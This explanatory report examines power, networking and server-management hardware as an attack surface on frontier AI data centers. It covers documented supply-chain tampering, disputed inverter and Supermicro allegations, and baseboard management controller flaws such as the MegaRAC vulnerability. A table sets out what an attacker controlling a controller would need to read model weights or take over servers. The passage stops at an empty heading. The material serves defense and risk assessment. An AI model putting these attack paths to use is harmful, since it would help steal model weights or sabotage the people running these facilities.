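# Power and networking hardware as an attack surface on frontier AI data centers

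## What hardware does a frontier AI data center depend on besides its chips?

A frontier AI data center is a building or campus that houses the specialized chips companies use to train and run their most capable AI models. Those chips depend on other equipment. Transformers, batteries and power converters supply electricity, while switches, optical modules and fiber carry data between the chips. Pumps and chillers remove heat, and a small separate computer in each server lets staff restart or update the server remotely. Many of these parts run their own software, and they come from a long list of suppliers. The data center's attack surface, meaning all the points where an intruder could gain a foothold, includes the power room and cable trays as well as the servers.

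Analysts usually measure these sites in megawatts. Epoch AI, a research group that works from satellite images, permits and its knowledge of how companies build data centers, ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest in late November 2026, with 1,246 MW of capacity for computing equipment. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, came next at 1,037 MW, followed by Oracle's Abilene site in Texas, which serves OpenAI, at 824 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent, which would bring Colossus 2's total capacity to roughly 1,500 to 1,900 MW. Average consumption typically runs at 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Epoch AI expects about four in five of these outside estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

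By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The number of Nvidia B300 chips alone at the Abilene site reached 302,400 on November 1, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, and in July 2026 OpenAI announced a 3.2 GW site in Georgia. A training run, the weeks or months of joint computation that produce a model, may occupy all of a site this size or share it with other work.

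### From the substation to the chip

Electricity reaches the site at thousands of volts, and equipment lowers it in stages to the roughly one volt that the processor inside a chip needs. Since power is voltage multiplied by current, delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traces this path stage by stage and gives the example of a 1 MW server rack, which would need about 20,000 amperes at the customary 48 volts. At 800 volts the same rack needs 1,250 amperes, which is why the industry is moving toward 800-volt direct current inside the building.

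The first stage is the substation. Hyperscale campuses (the very large sites of the biggest cloud and AI companies) almost always build their own, according to *Data Center Infrastructure* by the security vendor Nozomi Networks. A conventional substation transformer is a passive device made of metal windings and insulation. It runs no firmware, the software stored in a device that performs its basic functions, although its monitoring equipment may. The transformer's weakness is that it may take a long time to replace. Average waiting times for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024.

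The switchgear next to the transformer consists of circuit breakers and the protective relays that open them when current or voltage leaves its safe range. Modern relays are small computers with firmware, and operators commonly supervise them over a control network.

Next is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a system of batteries and electronics that carries the load when grid power fails or sags, until another source can take over. That source is usually a set of diesel generators, though some sites use gas turbines or fuel cells. In "double-conversion" mode, the UPS converts all incoming alternating current to direct current and back, so its electronics are always between the grid and the servers. In bypass mode, the grid feeds the servers directly. Both UPS units and generators have electronic controllers with firmware, and Siemens, which makes building and power equipment, counts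 them among the most connected physical systems in a data center. They normally have remote access so that operators and maintenance contractors can check batteries and engines without visiting the site.

Inside the rack, power supplies lower the voltage to about 48 volts, and some racks have their own batteries, which respond in under a millisecond. Converters on the server tray lower the voltage to around 12 volts. Voltage regulators beside or beneath the chip then lower it to about one volt and correct for changes in demand within a microsecond. Many regulators have digital controllers with adjustable settings, but a regulator normally has no network connection of its own, so anyone who wants to change its behavior after installation has to go through the server that contains it.

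Newer equipment is making this chain more programmable. Solid-state transformers, which manufacturers are developing, replace much of the passive transformer's iron with semiconductor switches controlled by software. They can steer power between racks and smooth out the swings in demand that AI workloads cause. Software control also means that an intruder could send commands to a transformer instead of only being able to damage it physically. Song and colleagues welcome the flexibility but warn that remote coordination opens entry points for false commands. They are also concerned about the energy-management functions of newer UPS systems.

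### Between the chips

During training, thousands of chips work in lockstep, performing the same calculation on different data and then combining their results over the network. A stalled link can therefore leave many chips waiting.

Each server connects to this network through network interface cards. A current model such as Nvidia's ConnectX-8 handles up to 800 gigabits per second and has processors that its owner can program. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), such a card can encrypt everything that leaves the server and observe the data that passes through it. Cards like this therefore feature both in plans for protecting a data center and in worries about its security. The card runs firmware, which staff usually manage through the server.

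The cards connect through switches, each of which has a specialized chip that forwards the traffic and a conventional operating system that configures the chip. Administrators routinely log in to switches remotely. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026) gives the length of the links between switches as 1 meter to 2 kilometers, and up to 10 kilometers across a campus. Electrical signals fade quickly with distance, so most of the longer links use light.

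An optical module, or transceiver, converts between electrical and optical signals. It is a plug-in part about the size of a finger, and in most designs it contains a signal processor. It looks like a connector, which may be why buyers seldom think of it as a computer. Evan Schuman of *Network World* reported an analyst's warning that modern modules often contain firmware, memory and management interfaces, and Cisco advertises that customers can monitor its modules in real time and upgrade them in the field. Staff normally access a module through the switch that holds it. The Next Web cites an estimate that Chinese companies supply nearly two-thirds of the world's modules, though these contain American and Japanese chips and lasers. The fiber itself is glass, with no firmware or login.

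### The management layer

Each server contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer with its own processor, firmware and network port. Staff can't attend to thousands of servers in person, so they use the BMCs to monitor servers, restart them or replace their software remotely, even when a server's main processor is off. Well-run sites put these controllers on a management network with restricted access, separate from the network that carries users' traffic and training data.

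A data center also depends on building management systems, which control cooling, power distribution, backup power and fire suppression, according to Claroty's *Enhancing Data Center Protection with OT Cybersecurity*. Other software gathers readings from all this equipment onto one screen. Engineers call such systems operational technology (OT), meaning computers that control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and generators. Information technology (IT) covers the servers and networks that store and process data. An OT failure can overheat a room or cut power to a circuit, whereas an IT failure leaves data wrong or missing.

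The security team usually looks after IT, while facilities staff, landlords or contractors often install and maintain the OT, and dozens of outside vendors may have remote access to it. TrendAI's *An Invisible Attack Surface* gives some idea of the resulting exposure. It reports 6,300 industrial and building-control devices that were reachable from the public internet within a kilometer of US data centers, though some may belong to neighboring buildings. Cyolo's *The Overlooked OT Security Risks in AI Data Centers* adds that many of the devices used ordinary business internet lines instead of the data centers' networks. Those devices may belong to someone else, or they may belong to a data center whose security team doesn't know about them, and the count doesn't show which. Both companies sell security products.

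Data center designers have long planned for equipment failure. They aim for availability of 99.999 percent or better, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, and they duplicate the main electrical and cooling paths to achieve it. This duplication protects against failures that affect one unit at a time, but much less when both units share firmware or a controller. O'Reilly's *Cybersecurity and Data Centers*, a handbook chapter, warns that one hacker's mouse click can bring down an entire site, which overstates the risk for data centers in general.

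### Three kinds of harm

Security specialists sort harms into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each has a concrete meaning here.

A loss of confidentiality means that someone copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, or the cryptographic keys that protect them. Whoever has the weights has the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from RAND, a US research organization, contrasted the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 with the cost of running such a model, which it put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). Frontier weights run to terabytes, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that this makes them harder to smuggle out than an idea or an algorithm. Their size is an obstacle to moving them off the site, but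 within it a single 800-gigabit network card could carry a terabyte in ten seconds. Keys are tiny by comparison, and an attacker might infer them from a side channel, an unintended physical signal, such as power use, that reveals something about a computation.

A loss of integrity means that the hardware returns or delivers wrong numbers and corrupts a training run, so the finished model is worse than its developers believe or different from what they intended. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that attackers on AI systems are widening their aims beyond theft to include slowing a system down or degrading its accuracy. Most of their examples involve software and data, so they are better evidence that attackers have these aims than that attackers would pursue them through hardware.

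A loss of availability means lost running time. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the training run's state from which it can restart, so the time lost to an interruption is the time since the last checkpoint plus the repair time. The total may be an hour for a tripped breaker, while for a destroyed transformer nearly all of it is repair time.

RAND limited its study to theft and excluded integrity and availability, so an organization that follows its advice on weights has directly addressed only theft.

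The pairings below are based on what each component does and what it connects to. They are plausible, which is a much weaker claim than saying someone has demonstrated them.

| Component | Runs firmware? | Normally reachable remotely? | Plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation transformer | No, apart from monitoring equipment | Monitoring only | Availability |
| Switchgear and relays | Yes | Often, over a control network | Availability |
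| UPS and backup generators | Yes | Often | Availability |
| Rack power supplies and batteries | Usually | Through rack management | Availability; confidentiality through side channels |
| Voltage regulators | Often | Only through the server | Integrity, availability; confidentiality through side channels |
| Network cards | Yes | Through the server | All three |
| Switches | Yes | Yes | All three |
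| Optical modules | Usually | Through the switch | Confidentiality, availability; integrity less clearly |
| Fiber | No | No | Confidentiality if traffic is unencrypted; availability |
| Management controllers | Yes | Yes, by design | All three |
| Building and cooling controls | Yes | Often | Availability |

Equipment near the grid connection handles no data, and compromising it can mostly only halt computation. The more serious risks are concentrated in server and network parts that carry data or can change how a chip runs.

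### How a part becomes hostile

In a supply-chain attack, an attacker compromises a product or supplier that the target relies on, for instance by altering a component's design, its firmware or the finished unit before delivery. IAPS lists cables, cooling and power systems among the possible targets, and classes hardware supply-chain attacks as a neglected problem. This method works even against parts that nobody can reach over a network. It is also difficult, because the attacker must get access to a factory, a warehouse or a shipment and then hope that the altered unit reaches the right building and passes inspection.

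An attacker can also break into a sound component after it arrives, through a software flaw, a stolen password or a contractor's maintenance connection. The component must have firmware or settings to change, and the attacker must have a way to reach it, so management controllers and UPS units are exposed to this kind of attack, unlike fiber. Firmware updates blur the line between tampering before and after delivery, because an intruder who has compromised the manufacturer can use an update to put malicious code on a device years after installation.

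Which of these attacks are realistic depends on the attacker. RAND divides attacking operations into five classes, OC1 to OC5, each of which includes the abilities of those below it, and pairs each with a security level meant to withstand it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reproduces the definitions. OC1 is an amateur with some training, several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 covers ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, such as a major criminal group, and also insiders, who have less money but already have access. OC4 is a standard operation by a leading state agency, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million, and the most capable countries can run more than 100 of these annually. OC5 is the handful of operations to which such a country gives top priority,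 with perhaps 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. Experts consulted for the paper judged that OC1 and OC2 attackers would find it substantially harder to compromise the hardware supply chain than to attack through software suppliers. Getting the hardware into place is a bigger barrier than its price. RAND points to a $180 USB cable that can give its owner full remote control of a device, but someone still has to get the cable into the building and plug it in.

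## Has power or network equipment been found tampered with before delivery?

Intelligence agencies are well documented to have intercepted network equipment in transit and altered it before it reached the target. In 2026, researchers also found remote-control functions in the factory firmware of a Chinese brand of router. There is less evidence of tampering with power equipment. Officials and journalists have described hidden radios in inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current, but nobody has published an examination of a unit altered to do harm. As of early December 2026, no public report describes a frontier AI data center compromised through a tampered power or network part.

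The strength of the evidence varies widely. An attacker's own records are strong evidence, as is a device that anyone can buy and test. An anonymous official's description of a device that no outsider has seen is much weaker. Finding an undocumented modem doesn't prove intent to harm, since a manufacturer may have innocently left it out of the manual.

### Cases with strong evidence

The best account of tampering in transit is a June 2010 article on an internal news site of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which described how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to its targets. Staff took the equipment to a secret location, installed implants that would later contact the agency, repacked the boxes and sent them on. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the article in 2014 from the files that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had copied. *Everybody Does It*,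 The Intercept's review of what those files contain on supply chains, reports that the NSA author called such interceptions "some of the most productive operations" of the agency's hacking unit.

*Der Spiegel* published a fuller version in 2015. According to a passage that the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015), one implant made contact after several months, and the agency used it to get further into the device and survey the network around it. Photographs from the same files show NSA employees opening a Cisco box. Cisco's spokesman pointed out that the book named no specific products or techniques, and said that if the interception did happen, "it happened without Cisco's knowledge or permission" (TechRadar, *If the US government tapped Cisco routers*). The company's chief executive complained to President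 Obama in a letter (Scuiletti, 2014, *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*), and Cisco later shipped some equipment to false addresses to make interception harder. The number of devices, the models and how long the practice lasted have never become public.

The Snowden files also cover US allies, in less detail. According to an internal wiki of the US intelligence agencies, France's foreign intelligence service supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002, and by 2004 it could read everything that passed through them. According to the same wiki, Germany's foreign intelligence service had set up front companies by 2005 to gain access to computer components. The claim about France comes from a source with only "indirect access," so it is weaker evidence than the NSA's description of its own work.

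The most violent case may also have involved a front company. On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded almost simultaneously, and handheld radios exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. Israel's prime minister acknowledged two months later that he had approved the operation. The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, which said that a Hungarian firm had made them under license. Press reports citing intelligence officials described that firm as an Israeli front. So a state can get thousands of altered units to a chosen customer without the customer noticing. But Hezbollah was buying a simple product through obscure intermediaries, whereas a large AI developer normally buys its main equipment from established manufacturers, and a new front company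 would have to compete with them.

The firmware case is more recent, and outsiders can check it. In 2026 Jacob Baines, of the security company VulnCheck, bought a cellular router made by Shenzhen Zhibotong Electronics (ZBT) and found that its firmware regularly contacted an outside server and ran any commands it sent back. VulnCheck believes the manufacturer installed the function at the factory and estimates that at least 100,000 affected units are in use, according to WaterISAC's *Backdoor Identified in Chinese-Made Zbtlink Router Firmware* (2026), a notice from the US water sector's security information center. The researchers took control of their own test router by posing as the server. They found the same function in 20 models, many of which other companies sell under their own names, according to Tom's Hardware's *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers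 sold worldwide*.

The purpose of the function is disputed. TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors* reports that ZBT rejected the accusation but stopped offering firmware downloads while it worked on a fix. In a follow-up, *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain*, Baines (2026) reported further implants. His team took over an abandoned internet address found in the firmware of a router sold on Amazon, and hundreds of routers contacted it, almost all of them in China. That looks more like domestic surveillance, or careless reuse of old code, than an operation against foreign infrastructure. The purpose makes little difference to the buyer, because anyone able to impersonate the server could take over the router. These are inexpensive cellular routers, not the switches that connect AI chips during training. At an AI site, they would more likely be found on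 a contractor's maintenance connection.

Counterfeit equipment is a separate problem. In 2020 the Finnish security company F-Secure took apart two counterfeit Cisco switches that a customer had discovered after a software update stopped them from working. The switches got around Cisco's checks for genuine equipment, but F-Secure found no backdoor (a hidden way in for an outsider). In 2024 a US court sentenced a Florida man, Onur Aksoy, to six and a half years in prison for importing tens of thousands of fake Cisco devices from China and Hong Kong. Some ended up in hospitals, schools and US military systems, including ones that supported combat aircraft. Prosecutors described a fraud, and the damage they cited was equipment that failed or worked badly. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) lists counterfeit chips among the current hardware risks to AI. The Cisco cases show that counterfeit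 equipment can get through the purchasing of careful organizations for years, even though the sellers may only have wanted money.

### Radios in inverters

Inverters matter to AI data centers because a UPS contains one, and some sites also have large batteries or solar panels. In May 2025 Reuters reported, in an article republished by TechCentral, that US experts who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. The report relied on two unnamed people, one of whom said that over the previous nine months experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

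Utilities usually install firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China, and the two people warned that an extra radio could bypass them. They named no manufacturer and wouldn't say how many devices the experts had found. Reuters couldn't learn how many units had been opened, so the share containing such devices can't be calculated from its story. The US Department of Energy replied that manufacturers often had trouble documenting what their products could do and that the functions "may not have malicious intent." China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called the smearing of the country's infrastructure achievements. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo."

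Neither of two later reports can count as independent confirmation of the May article, though both seemed to support it. In late May, the trade group Green Power Denmark announced that unexplained components had been found in equipment imported for the Danish energy network. In early June it ruled out any connection with the American inverters and said that its investigation didn't concern the solar sector. In August, the US Federal Highway Administration advised road agencies to scan solar-powered signs, cameras and chargers for undocumented cellular radios. The advisory cited federal and state reporting, but the agency's parent department told Reuters that the advisory "summarises public and unclassified reporting" (*US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure*, 2025). Some of that reporting may have been the May article itself.

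Uri Sadot, who runs a solar cybersecurity company, told pv magazine in September 2025 that he was still waiting for "a public, well-documented teardown" of an inverter with an illicit device, and that the burden of proof had not been met until then. Sadot had worked for an Israeli competitor of the Chinese manufacturers and had warned about remote control of inverters in the original Reuters story, so he had no obvious reason to play down the allegation.

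The government's own analysis followed in a report dated January 20, 2026, which the Energy Department gave to some energy companies but did not release to the public. Its national laboratories had inspected about 30 inverters and found "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality," according to the report as quoted by Nichola Groom of Reuters in February. Two units had communications that differed from the official documentation, but the department judged both differences unintentional and harmless. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* gives one explanation, which is that a product's documentation often covers only the communication features the manufacturer has switched on.

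The two accounts partly agree. Reuters' sources described communication devices missing from the documents, and the laboratories found two mismatches of roughly that kind. The accounts differ on what the devices were for and how dangerous they were. Nobody has said publicly whether the laboratories examined the same units that had alarmed the anonymous officials. The laboratories' findings did not prevent import restrictions. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission put foreign-made inverters on its Covered List of equipment judged an unacceptable security risk. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes a determination about what weaknesses in inverters "could enable," but does not cite a tampered unit.

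### How much 30 clean inverters can rule out

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all Chinese inverters contains a malicious device, that the laboratories drew their 30 units at random, and that their tests never miss one. Each unit is then clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all 30 are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^30. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

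(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Even under these ideal conditions, if 30 inverters are tested and all are clean, as many as 9.5 percent of all inverters could still contain a malicious device. A test of this size would usually miss tampering that affected a much smaller share.

| Share of inverters affected | Chance that 30 random units are all clean |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
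| 1% | 74% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 9.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.1% |

Tampering with even a small share of units could matter. An industry group estimates that more than 200 GW of Europe's solar capacity depends on Chinese-made inverters, and experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 GW could cause widespread disruption to electricity supplies. That is at most about 2 percent of the total, and a random sample of 30 units would miss tampering at that rate more often than not. An expert quoted by DW put the threshold at about 10 GW of 220 GW, which a sample of 30 would miss about a quarter of the time. Lowering the upper bound on the tampered share to 1 percent would take 299 clean units, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would take 2,995.

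The 30 inverters were probably not a random sample, and neither published account explains how the laboratories chose them. The clean result is more reassuring than the arithmetic implies if they picked models already under suspicion, and less reassuring if they tested whatever was at hand. Units of the same model also normally share firmware, so they don't count as independent tests of it. If the 30 inverters came from only five models, for example, the sample size for a factory-installed firmware function would be closer to five, and the upper bound would rise to 45 percent of models. However, one thorough examination of a model's firmware covers every unit that runs the same version.

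The larger difficulty for an AI developer is that random sampling looks for widespread tampering and can miss an attack on one customer. The NSA altered shipments to particular customers. A laboratory that bought a thousand routers of the same model from a shop and tested them would have found nothing wrong. The Energy Department's analysis is evidence against a mass campaign through inverters, but it provides very little evidence about a single delivery to one campus.

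The arithmetic also assumes a perfect test. If an inspection finds a malicious function only half the time, the upper bound doubles to 19 percent. The assumption is nearly right for an extra radio, which is a physical component that an inspector can see and which has to transmit to communicate. A function hidden in firmware adds no component. To exclude it, inspectors have to obtain the code, work out what it would do in circumstances they have not tested, and repeat the work after each update. Schneier (2019), in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, calls it impossible to verify that computer equipment is trustworthy, which is a fair description of a modern switch but too strong for a simple device whose code an inspector can read in full. The Energy Department's conclusion covers only wireless functions, so it leaves open whether any of the 30 inverters had a harmful function that used its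 ordinary wired connection.

### Remote access that the manufacturer built in

Sadot also told pv magazine that a manufacturer who wanted to control large numbers of inverters wouldn't need a hidden radio. Home and small commercial inverters already connect to the internet so that the manufacturer can service them.

In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and some other countries, and owners reported an on-screen message that the unit was not approved for use where they lived. Bastille, which sells equipment for detecting wireless devices, cites three people briefed on the incident and writes that "China" shut the inverters down remotely. That wording suggests a government operation, for which there is no public evidence. The shutdown led to a dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark, an American company that sells inverters, and it seems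 more likely that Deye was enforcing its sales territories. No one has publicly established who, if anyone, gave a command, how many units stopped or whether the shutdown affected any grid. DW reports that there is no known case of someone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

If the commercial explanation is right, nobody tampered with the Deye inverters. They did what their manufacturer designed them to do, and a laboratory looking for added components would have passed them. An AI data center operator would learn more by asking which suppliers can remotely change or stop its UPS units, and under what contract, than by looking for extra radios.

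Most of the ship-to-shore cranes in US ports come from ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned manufacturer. In 2024, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that cellular modems had been found on some of these cranes, in certain cases connected to operating equipment, and that the ports' contracts with ZPMC did not provide for them. ZPMC replied that its cranes posed no cybersecurity risk, and the ports' trade association knew of no security breach involving one. The modems' existence is well supported, but the committees did not show that anyone had used them for spying or sabotage, and remote monitoring and maintenance is an ordinary reason to fit a modem to a crane. Regardless of why a modem was installed, a port that doesn't know about it can't put a firewall in front of it.

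### Supermicro and the seized transformer

The most famous allegation of this kind concerns servers. In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had secretly added tiny chips to server motherboards at factories that supplied Supermicro, an American company that is now a major maker of AI servers. The article cited 17 anonymous sources and claimed the chips had reached more than 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

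Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no reason to doubt them. Supermicro then hired an outside firm, which Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, identified as Nardello & Co. The firm tested a sample of boards that included the type shown in the article and some that the named companies had bought. Supermicro (2018) told customers that the firm had found no malicious hardware. A review paid for by the accused company is not the best evidence, and a sample of motherboards has the same statistical limits as a sample of inverters.

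Bloomberg published a longer article on the subject in February 2021, which described a series of incidents over about a decade and quoted some former officials by name. Supermicro (2021) called it "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and quoted the NSA, which said of one new claim that it "cannot confirm that this incident" ever occurred, a weaker statement than a denial. Supermicro also quoted the director of national intelligence, who said in 2018 that "we've seen no evidence" of manipulation. Bloomberg has stood by its reporting.

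The stronger argument against the story is that nobody has publicly produced a chip. If altered boards had reached 30 companies, hundreds of engineers would have had the chance to find one. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, expected that somebody would already have published a photograph, but nobody has in the eight years since. Schneier also noted that a spy has easier and less conspicuous ways to get into network equipment, and state hackers have often broken into such devices after installation. These arguments don't rule out the method. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher who dismissed the story, told The Intercept that an attack as Bloomberg described it "would have worked."

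In the summer of 2019, federal officials diverted a Chinese-made transformer after it arrived at the port of Houston, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2020. It is the only large piece of power equipment that the US government is reported to have diverted for inspection. The transformer weighed about 500,000 pounds, and a federal power agency had ordered it for a substation in Colorado. Officials instead sent it to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which does classified work on nuclear weapons and energy security. The government has never published what Sandia found or why officials chose that transformer.

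The diversion shows that somebody in the government took the possibility of tampering seriously enough to give up a multimillion-dollar machine, but it doesn't show that the machine had been tampered with. A conventional transformer has no firmware, so any tampering would have to be in its monitoring and control equipment or take the form of physical defects that would make it fail early. A finding of sabotage would have been a strong argument for the import restrictions that successive administrations wanted, so the lack of a public finding may mean that Sandia found nothing. The result may also be classified, and outsiders can't tell which is true.

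### AI data centers

Thefts of AI hardware in transit have been confirmed, and one kind of alteration has been reported, but neither was an attack on a frontier model. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* puts the value of stolen equipment in the hundreds of millions. The thieves want to resell it, but the thefts show that criminals can get hold of such cargo between the factory and the customer.

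US authorities have hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers who divert them to China, according to Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). The trackers were usually in the packaging, but two people said that one 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had smaller trackers inside the servers. A third person had seen images of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro machines. Dell said it was unaware of any such program, Nvidia said it installs no secret trackers, and Supermicro declined to discuss its security practices. The report gives no indication that the devices did more than record a location. If the sources are right, a government agency has put undeclared electronics inside AI servers before delivery, the same physical step the NSA took with routers around 2010.

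No comparable case at a frontier developer's own site is public. The closest coverage is two articles published on October 29, 2026: *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) and *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). Both describe what researchers found to be possible, and neither reports that an intruder had done it to a working AI service.

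This absence is some evidence against mass tampering, because large AI companies employ many people who know the hardware well, and they buy so much equipment that many people would handle the altered units. It is much weaker evidence against tampering with a few units. In a secret 2009 assessment, which The Intercept published, US intelligence agencies called supply-chain operations "difficult and resource-intensive" but admitted that they lacked the technology to detect such operations reliably and that victims were unwilling to report them. Detection tools have improved since then, but an AI company that found an implant today would still have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a government might ask it to.

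The known cases also took years to become public. The public learned of the NSA's interceptions four years after the agency's own article about them, and only because an insider copied the files. The ZBT code had been on a public website since early 2015, according to Baines, but his team did not report what it did until eleven years later. Many of the largest AI sites have been running for less than two years, so any tampering with their equipment may not have become public yet.

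## What could someone who controls a server's management controller do?

Someone who controls a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can switch the server off, restart it, change how it starts up and often replace its firmware. They need further steps to take over the operating system or read model weights, and good security settings can block those steps. Attackers have used BMCs to destroy data on servers, and in June 2025 the US government announced that somebody was exploiting a severe flaw in a widely used brand of BMC firmware. No publicly known case involves a frontier AI developer.

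### How the controller works

The BMC has its own operating system and runs on standby power, so it stays on whenever the server is plugged in, even if the server is switched off. Administrators reach it through a web page or a management protocol, often the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), whose current version dates from 2004. Programs on the server can usually communicate with the BMC too, so an intruder who has broken into the server's operating system can try to get into the BMC from there.

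The controller has so much power because it is meant for emergencies. When a server crashes, a technician needs to see its screen, use its keyboard, start it from a different disk image or install new firmware without help from the broken operating system. The IPMI specification allows a controller "full access to system memory and I/O space," according to *The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer* (Schneier on Security, 2013). Server designs differ in how much of that access they grant.

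Antivirus programs and similar tools run inside the operating system, so they can't see what the controller does. An implant in the controller's firmware can also survive when staff wipe the disks and reinstall everything. But an outsider who sends commands to the controller has to exchange traffic with it, and an operator who watches the management network may notice. *A Historic First*, from Eclypsium, which sells products that check firmware, therefore goes too far in claiming that network monitoring can't detect a compromised controller. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) recommends this kind of monitoring, and also warns against letting the infrastructure and security teams each leave responsibility for controllers to the other.

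The table separates what an attacker gets with the controller from what depends on how the operator has set up the server.

| Action | What the attacker needs besides the controller |
|---|---|
| Switch the server off or restart it | Nothing |
| Read temperatures, fan speeds and power use | Nothing |
| Change how the server starts | Usually nothing, though a separate firmware password can block some changes |
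| Replace firmware | Nothing if the hardware accepts unsigned firmware; otherwise a flaw in the signature check |
| Enter the operating system | A password, or a startup process that the controller can alter |
| Read stored files | An unencrypted disk, or control of the running system |
| Read weights in memory | Control of the operating system or direct access to memory, and no effective memory protection |
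| Take over other servers | A shared management network, plus passwords or flaws that work on those servers |

In a test, Nvidia security researchers who had full control of a server's BMC used its remote console to get into the operating system without a user's password. The server's disk was unencrypted, and Secure Boot, a feature that stops a server from starting software without a valid signature, was off. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes the test and reports that the researchers found 18 flaws in a firmware package common in data center servers and wrote working attacks for nine of them.

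Turning on Secure Boot might not have been enough, because the researchers confirmed that they could disable it from the controller. Operators can rely on it only if their hardware prevents the controller from changing that setting. Nvidia reported the flaws to American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies the firmware, so that AMI could fix them for all its customers. The attacks were easier because the firmware lacked several memory-error protections that ordinary computers have had for years.

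An attacker who controls a server's management controller (BMC) may also have to take over a second controller to reach the AI chips. Nvidia's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems have such a controller, which manages the board that holds the chips. In September 2025 Nvidia fixed a flaw that could give an administrator of the BMC administrator access to the second controller. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists running code, stopping service and tampering with data as possible effects. Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2025) describes the fix as blocking unauthorized access from one controller to the other. The affected GB300 and B300 firmware had version numbers below 1.0, so it was probably an early release that few customers ran.

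### The MegaRAC flaw

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's firmware for management controllers. The flaw let an attacker who could reach a controller over a network become its administrator without a password. AMI gave it 10.0, the top score on the standard severity scale, and released fixed versions the same month. Many server makers use MegaRAC, so the flaw affected several brands. The Stack lists Asus, ASRock, Gigabyte, HPE, Lenovo, NetApp and Siemens among them. Nvidia also uses AMI's controller firmware in some of its systems.

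On June 25, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. According to Eclypsium, it was the first controller flaw on that list. The US government's vulnerability database, NVD, lists July 16 as the deadline for federal agencies to apply the fix or stop using the product.

The public knows very little about how attackers have exploited the flaw. CISA said it had "evidence of active exploitation" but didn't identify an attacker, victim or motive, or say how many servers were affected. GCVE lists ransomware use as "Unknown" and records successful exploitation with 80 percent confidence, but its source is CISA's listing, so the record isn't independent evidence. In *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, Goodin (2025) wrote that the flaw could give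 hackers complete control of thousands of servers, but nobody has published a count of the servers attackers actually took over.

According to Eclypsium, an attacker could use this flaw to install malware beneath the operating system, alter firmware, restart servers in an endless loop and permanently damage hardware with excess voltage. Eclypsium doesn't report that anyone has done these things. It also thinks state hackers and criminals have probably noticed that controllers offer a way to disrupt AI work. That seems likely, but nothing public connects the exploitation of this flaw to an AI company.

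### Implants and other flaws

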